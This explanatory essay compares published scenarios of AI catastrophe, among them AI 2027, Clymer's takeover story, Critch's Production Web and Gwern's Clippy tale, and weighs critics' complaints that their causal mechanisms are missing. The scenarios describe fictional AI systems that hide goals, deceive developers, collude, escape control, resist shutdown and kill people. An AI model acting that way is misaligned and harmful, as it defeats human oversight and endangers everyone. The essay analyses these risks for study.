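# Nuclear, biological and food-supply routes to AI catastrophe, and how well their causal steps are explained

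## What is an AI catastrophe, and what would explain how it happens?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system's actions, or people's use of one, kill people or ruin their lives on a vast scale. The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, also signed, though the leaders of Meta did not. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed too, according to the Center for AI Safety's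 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence does not explain how AI would kill anyone. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the signatories kept it to twenty-two words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Its brevity helped attract a broad range of signatories but left at least one uneasy. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier (*On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, 2023) wrote that catastrophic risk from AI and robotics is worth worrying about, but that he expected people to see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

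The New York Times, in an article that also ran as the Oman Observer's *How could AI destroy humanity?*, called warnings of AI catastrophe "notably light on details". In the article's own sketch, companies give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and military weapons. The next step is "From there, they could cause problems", which leaves out nearly everything that needs explaining. Two years later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) were still asked "But how?" often enough that they wrote a set of fictional futures in reply, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity, and critics have built a wider case on the same gap.

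### Three endpoints

Explaining how an AI catastrophe could happen requires specifying the outcome, and the debate is careless about outcomes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found people on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use more careful terms and distinguish three endpoints that a chain of events might reach. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but has no influence over its own future and no realistic way to regain it.

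The gap between a very large disaster and extinction is easy to underrate. A disease that killed 99 of every 100 people would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would leave about 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are scattered across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Proof that such a disease could exist would show that a catastrophe is possible, but it would not explain how the survivors die, since they may live on remote islands or be immune. Extinction would need a further mechanism that reaches them, and a RAND study has since looked for such mechanisms route by route. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, so an event can meet their definition without causing extinction.

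The permanence of collapse or disempowerment is particularly hard to establish. A society that has not recovered fifty years after a disaster may still recover in the next fifty. Disempowerment need not involve a disaster. People could hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until the institutions that could reverse the arrangement no longer work. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people routinely take back authority they have delegated when they dislike the result.

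These distinctions also affect what a probability means, since two experts who give different figures for "existential risk" may disagree only about the definition of the term. Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve it for extinction, because most of the AI debate is about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki apply it to all three endpoints. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which he illustrates with several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. That description fits extinction well, but it fits a slow, comfortable loss of influence less well.

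### Where the harm starts

The same endpoint can have quite different beginnings, and safeguards that suit one may be useless against another.

Misuse is harm that people do by using an AI system for a harmful purpose. Controlling who gets access and limiting what the system will assist with help prevent it, but making the system follow instructions better does not, because it may already work exactly as its makers intended. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places misuse and crime among the risks that already show up more clearly than most others in model capabilities and real incidents. The best-documented cases are modest in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, which are serious for the victims but far from mass death.

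In an accident, nobody intends the harm. A system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Accidents can also happen when every department in an organisation makes a reasonable choice but nobody checks their combined effect.

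Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, as they usually could after an ordinary accident. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The system need not hate humans, since it might resist interruption only because interruption would get in the way of a badly chosen goal. Whether any particular system would behave like this is an empirical question.

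Competition can also lead companies or states to cut their testing short, even when all of them would prefer to move carefully, because each expects the others not to wait. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this competition more as something that worsens other risks than as a first cause. It can shorten evaluations, reduce safety margins and make people reluctant to intervene, which makes misuse, accidents and loss of control harder to stop.

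Critch and Tsimerman instead sort their futures by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. They count a future as intentional even if the killers meant only some of the deaths, so a limited war that escalated out of control and killed nearly everyone would count as intentional, although no one had wanted that result. The source of the harm and the way it grew are more useful than this label for working out what might have stopped the war.

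### Pathways, mechanisms and threat models

A pathway is a chain of events that leads from something an AI system does, or something people use it for, to a catastrophe. A mechanism is an account of how one step in a pathway produces the next, including what could stop it. Working out the mechanisms is much harder than sketching a pathway, because it requires knowledge of laboratories, armies, power grids or food markets as well as of AI.

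A threat model states who or what causes the harm, by what means and against which defences. The term carries associations from computer security, where the threat is normally a person, and Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks have no clear attacker. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues uses threat modelling in a wider sense that leaves room for accidents, extending it to any way in which a system could "otherwise cause harm".

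AI developers write threat models partly to decide what to test. One developer acknowledges in its safety framework, reproduced in part in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that the pathway to a catastrophic outcome is often extremely complex and involves many elements outside the model. The developer therefore tests for one essential part of the pathway. If a model enables that part in a way nothing else does, the developer then checks whether barriers remain between the model and the catastrophe. An alarming test result is therefore evidence about only one part of the pathway. For loss of control, even the pathway is only roughly described, and Bengio and colleagues count the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence.

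### The steps and the barriers between them

For pathways that run through a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a general sequence:

1. A hazardous process begins, and AI plays a part in it.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows.
6. Survivors fail to preserve or recover what they need.
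7. The outcome becomes permanent, at one of the three endpoints.

Each causal link between steps needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. Evidence that AI can start a hazardous process doesn't show whether the effects would spread, and evidence that they would spread doesn't show whether anyone could stop them. A barrier is anything that keeps one step from producing the next, such as a permission that an AI system lacks, a stock of vaccine, or an official with the authority to refuse.

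The order is only illustrative. Some steps may happen together, a pathway may start partway down the list, and people could reach a permanent endpoint during the catastrophe instead of after it. Gradual disempowerment has fewer steps. People transfer authority to AI systems, gradually lose their own influence, and then have no realistic way to regain it. Blocking one arrow closes only one pathway.

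The sequence has a counterpart in probability. Let C be a specified catastrophe in which AI plays a part, E the arrival at any of the three endpoints, and Q the chance of avoiding all of them once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, which need no catastrophe. The first term depends heavily on Q. For illustration, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and humanity would avoid a permanent endpoint 99 times in 100, the first term is 0.1 per cent. If humanity would avoid it only half the time, the first term is 5 per cent. Two people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe could therefore differ fiftyfold on this part of the risk. Q can also mislead, because it can fall while the world becomes safer. This would happen if a policy prevented mainly the milder catastrophes, since the remaining ones would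 be worse on average.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities or provide new data, so their scheme can serve as a checklist but not as a forecast. It does show where evidence is likely to be lacking. Researchers can test whether an AI system helps a user with a dangerous task, or how quickly operators notice that something is wrong, but nobody can run an experiment on the last two steps.

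### A failure that stopped

An ordinary power cut shows how barriers work, or only partly work, in practice. On 9 August 2019 lightning struck the British electricity grid. Such strikes are common, and the grid's protection systems cleared this one in under a tenth of a second, The Independent reported. Moments later an offshore wind farm at Hornsea and a gas power station at Little Barford, more than 100 miles apart, lost output. *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*, by the energy regulator Ofgem, found that these two losses and a smaller loss of local generation set off the power cut.

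The first line of defence was spare power, which failed because regulations required about 1,000 megawatts of it and the two sites had taken away 1,378. When supply falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops from its normal 50 hertz. According to the UK government's *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019), it fell past the legal limit of 49.5 to 48.8, at which point an automatic scheme disconnected more than a million customers to protect the rest. This removed about 973 megawatts, or roughly 5 per cent of demand. But about 600 megawatts of small local generators disconnected at the same moment, through the scheme itself or in some other way, so the net relief was only some 350 megawatts, less than the scheme was designed to provide.

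It was enough. According to the grid operator, National Grid ESO, the control room brought in additional generation, and the frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the final report by E3C, a committee on energy emergencies, states that all customers had power again after 45 minutes. The outage also affected other services. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) lists more than 500 disrupted rail services and attributes the wider disruption to the providers' own safety systems or to faults in their backup supplies.

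In terms of the sequence, a hazardous process had real effects, which spread some way before intervention succeeded. The barrier that held worked by disconnecting people from the power supply, so it caused hardship and did not protect everyone. It reduced demand, whereas the barrier that failed, spare power, was meant to add supply. Sienicki and Sienicki stress this kind of difference because protections that rely on the same infrastructure, communications or institutions can all fail at once, however many there are.

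To argue that the lightning could have ended civilisation, someone would have to show that the automatic cut-off could have failed, that engineers might then have been unable to restart the grid, that hospitals, water and food supplies could then have failed for long enough and in enough countries to kill vast numbers of people, and that the survivors might never have been able to rebuild. Evidence of how badly the railways were disrupted that day would not support any of these steps.

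## Which routes to catastrophe have been proposed?

Most accounts that follow an AI catastrophe all the way to its end are stories. In two of the four best-known stories, an AI system kills most people with disease and weapons. In another, automated companies use up the land, water and air that people need. The last ends with missile launches, although the missiles are probably not what kills people. An unexplained step matters more in the story that is a forecast than in the one that is openly fiction.

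### Disease and weapons

The forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Its five writers, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, aimed for "predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. They also acknowledge that "much of this is guesswork". In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

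The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain and the US government refuse to slow down for fear of losing to China. OpenBrain has used AI to speed up its own research until one model, Agent-4, is better at that research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. In the scenario, this happens because training rewarded success at hard tasks but could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

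Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It persuades the military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the building of robot factories. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs.

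In mid-2030, Consensus-1 treats the remaining humans as an obstacle to its factories and kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The text is roughly 120,000 characters long and describes these killings in two sentences. In a third sentence, robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, but no living human remains, so the scenario ends in extinction.

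The scenario also includes the threat of people misusing AI for biological attacks. In July 2027, an outside evaluator finds that a new public model could help amateurs with a biological weapon. No attack follows, and by the end of the year people cite this as a reason to dismiss further warnings.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's biological ending is "far from the slam-dunk" it appears to be, because it assumes that only one side benefits from advanced AI. In the scenario, most diseases are curable by late 2029, yet a few months later people have no effective protection against a new one. Buterin finds it implausible that such a world would lack wearable devices that protect against arbitrary infections. He grants that this argument does not cover some of the scenario's other weapons, such as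 mosquito-sized killer drones.

His objection holds only if people have capable AI that is not working with the hostile one. In the race ending they don't, because the American and Chinese systems have been colluding since 2028 and Consensus-1 has no rival. Much therefore depends on that collusion, which AI 2027 covers in one paragraph and a note on how two AIs might enforce a bargain.

Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) uses similar means but reaches a different endpoint. Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that included a reading of the story. He says the story is "not a prediction" and that he does not expect progress to be so fast or AI to be so hard to tame. He also calls it his worst nightmare and "disturbingly plausible", and hopes some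 foresight will help keep it fictional.

In his plot, a model called U3 develops hidden goals during training, takes control of its developer's data centres and gets copies of itself into other countries. It strikes early because rival AI systems are growing stronger. It tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range conventional missiles, and then releases engineered diseases. Once a fifth of the world's population is dead, U3 offers governments vaccines and crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts, and the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. By January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity, about 240 million people, is alive. U3 could kill the survivors too, but it has kept "a grain of morality" and houses them in glass domes. Some learn to enjoy life again, but none can influence the world outside, so the endpoint is permanent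 disempowerment.

Clymer pays more attention to barriers than the other writers do. U3 hopes for a full nuclear war between the two powers but doesn't get one. Other AI systems warn officials about U3, but the officials suspect lagging companies of trying to hold back the leader. Surviving armed forces attack U3's bases, but many are decoys.

The story's weakest causal step may be how U3 keeps the industry it depends on running. A reader commented under the story that 3 per cent of humanity could not maintain the industry an AI needs, so U3 would soon stop functioning. U3 has stocked bases on every major continent and recruited people to work in them. Clymer asserts that the bases' output grows, but he does not show how they would replace the supply chains of a world economy. The dates are also inconsistent, since the war starts in July 2026 but the epidemic, which breaks out two weeks into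 the war, is dated to June.

Halfway through the story, Clymer stops to discuss the trouble he had with it. He was 22 and had not seriously studied biology since high school. He was tempted to rely on what he calls a "superintelligence of the gaps", an AI so far beyond human ability that its victory seems to need no explanation. He found this unsatisfying and continued, warning that his guesses were "probably wildly off".

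### Exhausted land, water and air

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories about the end of humanity in which there is no single villain. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors, rather than one, have advanced AI. In the main story, called the Production Web, companies adopt software that can do the work of managers, and companies that don't adopt it lose business. Automated firms in materials, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until together they can run without outside input.

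The companies' goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies harm anyone, and regulators lose track of how they operate. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. Resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, then run out.

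Critch tells the story four times to draw attention to processes that tend to reach the same result whichever actors carry out the steps. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year. His everyday example of such a process is a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who walks in front, and if one member wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up.

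In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going by removing slower producers, including humans. If Critch is right, correcting one AI system or closing one company would not be enough to stop it. He offers the stories as illustrations for AI researchers because he wants them to study how groups of systems and institutions behave. He says he is presenting problems and not solutions.

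Critch's argument is much stronger on how people lose control than on how they die. All four versions end with the same sentence about depleted resources. In the fastest one, robot-run farms are feeding a large fraction of humanity for free shortly before the end, and Critch does not explain why they stop. A fully automated company could also serve its human shareholders faithfully while trading in the same web, so the story needs a reason why no such company uses its wealth to keep people alive. Nor does he address whether machines could displace enough farmland to starve humanity.

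The same post contains two much shorter stories under the name "Flash War". Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens all-out annihilation if attacked. One system malfunctions and raises a false alarm. In the first story the retaliation is automatic, and in the second human officials order it because they believe the alarm. Everyone dies in both. Critch argues that better detectors would help, but that deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause.

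### A story that leaves out the deaths

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story labelled as fiction. Its stated purpose is to help readers imagine how a "hard takeoff", a leap from ordinary to overwhelming capability within days, could happen with only known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger. Its headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century".

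In one proposed scenario, a researcher starts a routine training run and leaves it unattended overnight. The model reads an old text about an evil AI named Clippy, which pretends to be safe and then turns on people to make paperclips. The model notices that its situation resembles Clippy's and starts behaving like Clippy, because taking over the world would let it set its own reward as high as possible. It escapes, steals money, rents computing power and spreads to about a billion devices. The authorities shut down much of the internet, which causes a global recession but doesn't stop the model.

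The first week takes up most of the story. Gwern links many of the technical steps to published research but says almost nothing about what happens to people. Gwern hints at microscopic machines that consume them, lists lapses in the handling of nuclear weapons, and confirms in a bracketed aside that the deaths are real. The last event is the launch of the world's remaining intercontinental missiles. They more likely carry the AI into space than deliver a final nuclear attack, because Earth is already secure for the AI by that point and the launch follows the question "What about the stars?" The last three headings, from "1 Year" to "1 Century", have no text under them, so extinction is implied but never described.

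### Who, if anyone, meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicide by who, if anyone, intends it, which separates the Production Web, where nobody wants anyone dead, from Consensus-1, which kills on purpose. Their five classes run from no intent to kill to intent held by an AI system. The classes cover every possible case, but one event can fit several of them. If two states went to war and an AI system with its own aims killed the survivors, both the states and the AI would have meant to kill. To avoid double counting, Critch and Tsimerman go through the classes in a fixed order and put each event in the first one that fits. They do not present this order as a ranking by likelihood. The class for AI intent comes last, so it holds only events in which no human intended omnicide.

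They wrote one story for each class. In the unintentional one, robots become common assistants from 2027, gain legal rights in more and more places, and by 2030 outcompete people in almost every job. Humans end up as a small minority of both consumers and voters. Farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops, and most people starve. The machines kill some violent protesters, but no one sets out to kill humanity.

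In the story about states, automation makes countries prosperous and self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a war. Armies hand control of tens of millions of drones to AI, and leaders who want to look tough write their red lines into the software. They could reverse this policy, but doing so is difficult in practice and looks weak to voters. One border violation then triggers an automatic response that crosses another red line, and the exchanges grow into a global war that the machines keep fighting even as the people they defend die out.

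For institutions, Critch and Tsimerman imagine robotics companies that build and run their own robot fleets and no longer depend on the outside economy. One of them destroys foreign spy drones, launches an unauthorised counterattack and enters armed conflict with its own government. Similar conflicts break out elsewhere. A desperate company then releases a lethal disease, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months.

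In the next story, groups want humanity gone, some to punish it for past evils and some to make room for AI. They rehearse their plans in simulated worlds until they have removed the points at which a real attempt would fail. "Most or all humans" then die in the attacks and the conflicts that follow. The story explains the groups' motives and preparation, but Critch and Tsimerman do not say what the attacks consist of. It also requires a simulation accurate enough to reveal every obstacle in the real world, which is a very large assumption.

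In the AI story, a social media system acquires a fleet of entertainment robots and bribes an employee of another company to give it a more general AI. The two systems announce that they have taken control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A global war between humans who accept their rule and humans who reject it kills a large part of humanity. The systems keep the survivors comfortable until a robot economy can run without them, and then use them as raw material. This example is somewhat hard to classify under the sorting rule, because people mean to kill one another in the war. It belongs in the AI class only if the later extermination counts as the omnicide.

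Clymer's scenario is hard to classify for the same reason. The United States and China intend to kill when they go to war, but U3 causes the war, and U3's diseases cause most of the deaths. The other scenarios are easier to classify. The Production Web is unintentional, and Consensus-1 and Clippy both belong in the AI category.

Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing. They also propose no preventive measures, arguing that any such measure requires somebody with the power to enforce it, which is a political question.

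### Routes that begin with human decisions

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* catalogues what people might do with very powerful AI that obeys them, and excludes AI takeover. He uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions. His main groups of outcomes are war, lasting totalitarian rule and "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without any single decisive disaster. A further group covers futures that look acceptable but fall far short of what was possible.

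Martin uses intuition to score scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance that they end in existential catastrophe. The stories he attaches to them are speculative and are meant to ensure that readers have the same risk in mind. He considers war the biggest threat because it offers clear routes to mass destruction. He considers decay more plausible but less severe, because he finds no obvious path from most forms of it to existential catastrophe. In one example, a computer virus spreads through interconnected AI services and cuts off tens of millions of people from their money and essential services. Panic and economic collapse follow, and then experts slowly rebuild the systems. An outline like this makes the lack of a path to extinction easier to see than a story written to end in extinction would.

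Martin started from a survey that asked researchers to divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among five scenarios and an "other" option. Going by the medians, they gave 20 per cent to "other" and about 40 per cent to war, misuse and "other" together, so the famous takeover stories cover only part of what worried them. They had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

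### Where the detail goes

The table compares the four best-known scenarios. For Critch it covers the Production Web.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer | Critch | Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered as | Forecast | Story, "not a prediction" | Illustration | Fiction |
| Stated purpose | Accurate prediction and a wide debate | Foresight that keeps the story fictional | Research on processes with many actors | Help in imagining a very fast takeoff |
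| Who acts | One misaligned AI system | One misaligned AI system | Many automated companies | An escaped AI system and its copies |
| Why | People are in the way of its factories | It wants power before rival AIs grow stronger | Competition rewards production | It wants to secure its reward |
| Broad means | Disease, then drones | War between states, then disease | Loss of land, water and oxygen | Unclear; hints of microscopic machines |
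| Endpoint | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Extinction | Extinction, by implication |
| Steps explained | Automated research, misalignment, political influence, robot economy | Hidden goals, spread, war, collapse of states | Automation, loss of oversight, dependence on the companies | Escape, fundraising, spread, self-improvement |
| Steps assumed | Weapons that work almost everywhere, no independent defence, drones that find every survivor | Very fast biological research, industry that survives the collapse | Why food production stops, why nobody protects the last resources | Nearly everything between control of computers and human death |

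Three of the four accounts mostly describe how AI gains power and cover the deaths in a few sentences at most. The fourth, Clymer's, describes an epidemic, a counterattack and an aftermath at some length.

Kokotajlo and colleagues choose this emphasis because, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, two and a half years before the killing. The lessons they draw from the scenario concern automated research and the power of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. One of the scenario's writers also described the endings to Lawfare in terms of control, saying that nobody controls the AIs in one and a committee of executives and government officials does in the other.

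If control is lost that early, prevention should concentrate on the years before 2028, and the choice of weapon matters less. Early loss of control could still lead to different outcomes. Consensus-1 kills everyone, while U3 keeps its survivors in domes, because the writers make different assumptions about what the AI would care about. *AI 2027* gives no probability for its assumption.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they were trying to predict the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still described a specific strategy because, they say, much of the project's value would have been lost if they had simply claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win.

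## Why do critics say the mechanism is missing, and what is the reply?

Some people dismiss the question of how AI would kill anyone by using the same chess comparison, in which a weak player can expect to lose to a champion without foreseeing any of the champion's moves. Critics object that vague scenarios don't help anyone decide what to do, that a capable system need not be powerful, that large probabilities need detailed arguments, and that a theory compatible with every possible observation cannot be tested.

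The two sides do seem to disagree mainly about mechanisms. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. It then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find root disagreements, those that do not depend on any other. About 40 per cent of these concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a cross-section of experts, and language models did the classifying, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

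### Warnings that nobody can act on

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that most warnings about loss of control establish only that a disaster is conceivable. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligent system would outwit any attempt to contain it. A catalogue of AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues lists ways people could misuse AI, but for true loss of control it offers only a general conjecture about deception. A 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warns that an AI system's goals could clash with human interests, but does not explain how the system would then cause large-scale damage. An official who read all three would learn that a disaster might happen, but not what to protect or which warning signs to look for.

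Some people who take the risk seriously make the same complaint about their own side. They say that when someone finds a flaw in a proposed way AI could kill everyone, the reply is that the flaw doesn't matter because a superintelligence would find another way. Because this keeps happening, they argue, nobody has properly examined even the plausible scenarios.

As an alternative, Dubber and Lazar describe military AI cyber agents, systems that plan and carry out cyber operations without human supervision. States have reason to build them because threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water gives a government leverage, and automatic retaliation could appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry might then push governments to deploy the agents before testing them properly. An agent that escaped human control could copy itself to other networks, so shutting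 down one copy would not end the danger, whereas an escaped drone would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. None of this requires superintelligence. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest part of such a system.

Because the threat is specific, Dubber and Lazar can propose specific remedies. They want governments to keep these tools away from proxy groups and criminals, fund research into detecting and disabling them, and ensure that power and water systems can run manually when their networks fail. They answer the objection that autonomous software is too brittle to do much harm by pointing to two simple computer worms that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. They doubt that a ban would work, partly because a cyber weapon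 loses its value once a state discloses it for inspection.

This account is clear partly because Dubber and Lazar set a lower threshold for catastrophe than extinction. They count any event of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses, and they put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. They explain how the process might start and why people might fail to stop it, but they do not estimate how long power and water would stay off, how many countries would lose them at once or how many people would die. The agents they describe could be a serious danger, but the paper does little to explain how AI could cause extinction.

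More recent and more alarming warnings have the same gap. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That would be a disaster, but someone would still have to explain how it led to deaths on a vast scale.

A vague scenario can still support specific advice if the advice concerns an early step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They want a treaty under which states would monitor most high-performance AI chips and halt any research that could lead to superintelligence, according to *The Case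 for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). States could monitor chips without knowing which weapon a superintelligence would choose.

This answers the complaint about guidance, but it works less well for drastic remedies than for modest ones. Manual controls for water pumps are cheap and also useful in a storm, so a government can justify them on thin evidence. A worldwide halt to a line of research would be a very large loss if the danger turned out not to exist. The more drastic the remedy, the more it matters that someone can explain the harm it prevents, even though some people withhold details for fear of helping an attacker.

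Detailed stories are also useful even if they don't come true. Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to a fictional AI called Sable that takes over the world, and Kraus treats the obstacles Sable faces as a list of possible defences. Sable might have failed if its developers had taken the warning signs seriously or guarded the model better, or if biological laboratories had tightened their security.

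### A capable system may have little power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the missing mechanism is the step from capability to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, rising capability leads to loss of control only if the AI system also gains power. Many people who fear superintelligence think nobody could prevent that, so they focus on giving the system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, and focus on denying AI systems power.

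Critics expect ordinary caution to prevent much of the danger. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owner would shut it down and send it back for redesign long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has performed well on lesser ones, and they can add audits, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what it may access.

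Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly in dangerous settings, but one of their essay's own examples makes this look less dependable. A company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the tool had done well in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of the cases. They cite the failure to explain why adoption is slow, but the hospitals had already adopted this tool. A system that deceived its testers would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it.

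Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular version of the same argument, which holds that people would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten them. People would have to build it, give it resources, automate the whole economy and let it near weapons of mass destruction, and they could still switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money, win allies, gain unauthorised access and prepare for an attempted shutdown. They have more hope that people could choose not to build it, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that employs one of the paper's authors, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

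Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on what "superintelligence" means. A system defined as able to overcome any obstacle people put in its way would get past the checkpoints by definition, but nobody has shown that such a system can exist. If the word means only a system that thinks far better than people do, whether it would get past each checkpoint is an open question that depends on how well people had guarded it.

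Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two gaps that matter for the proposed routes to catastrophe. First, it leaves out military AI, although armed forces might hand power to machines because they fear a rival, and much of what they do is secret. Second, caution within organisations does not slow criminals. In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on the later steps of an attack. For example, someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical know-how, and people can block each of these.

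Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They call society's ability to absorb shocks the most neglected defence and want it to become central. So the dispute has moved from whether AI will be extraordinarily capable to whether the obstacles between capability and power will hold, which is a question about mechanisms.

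### What the chess comparison assumes

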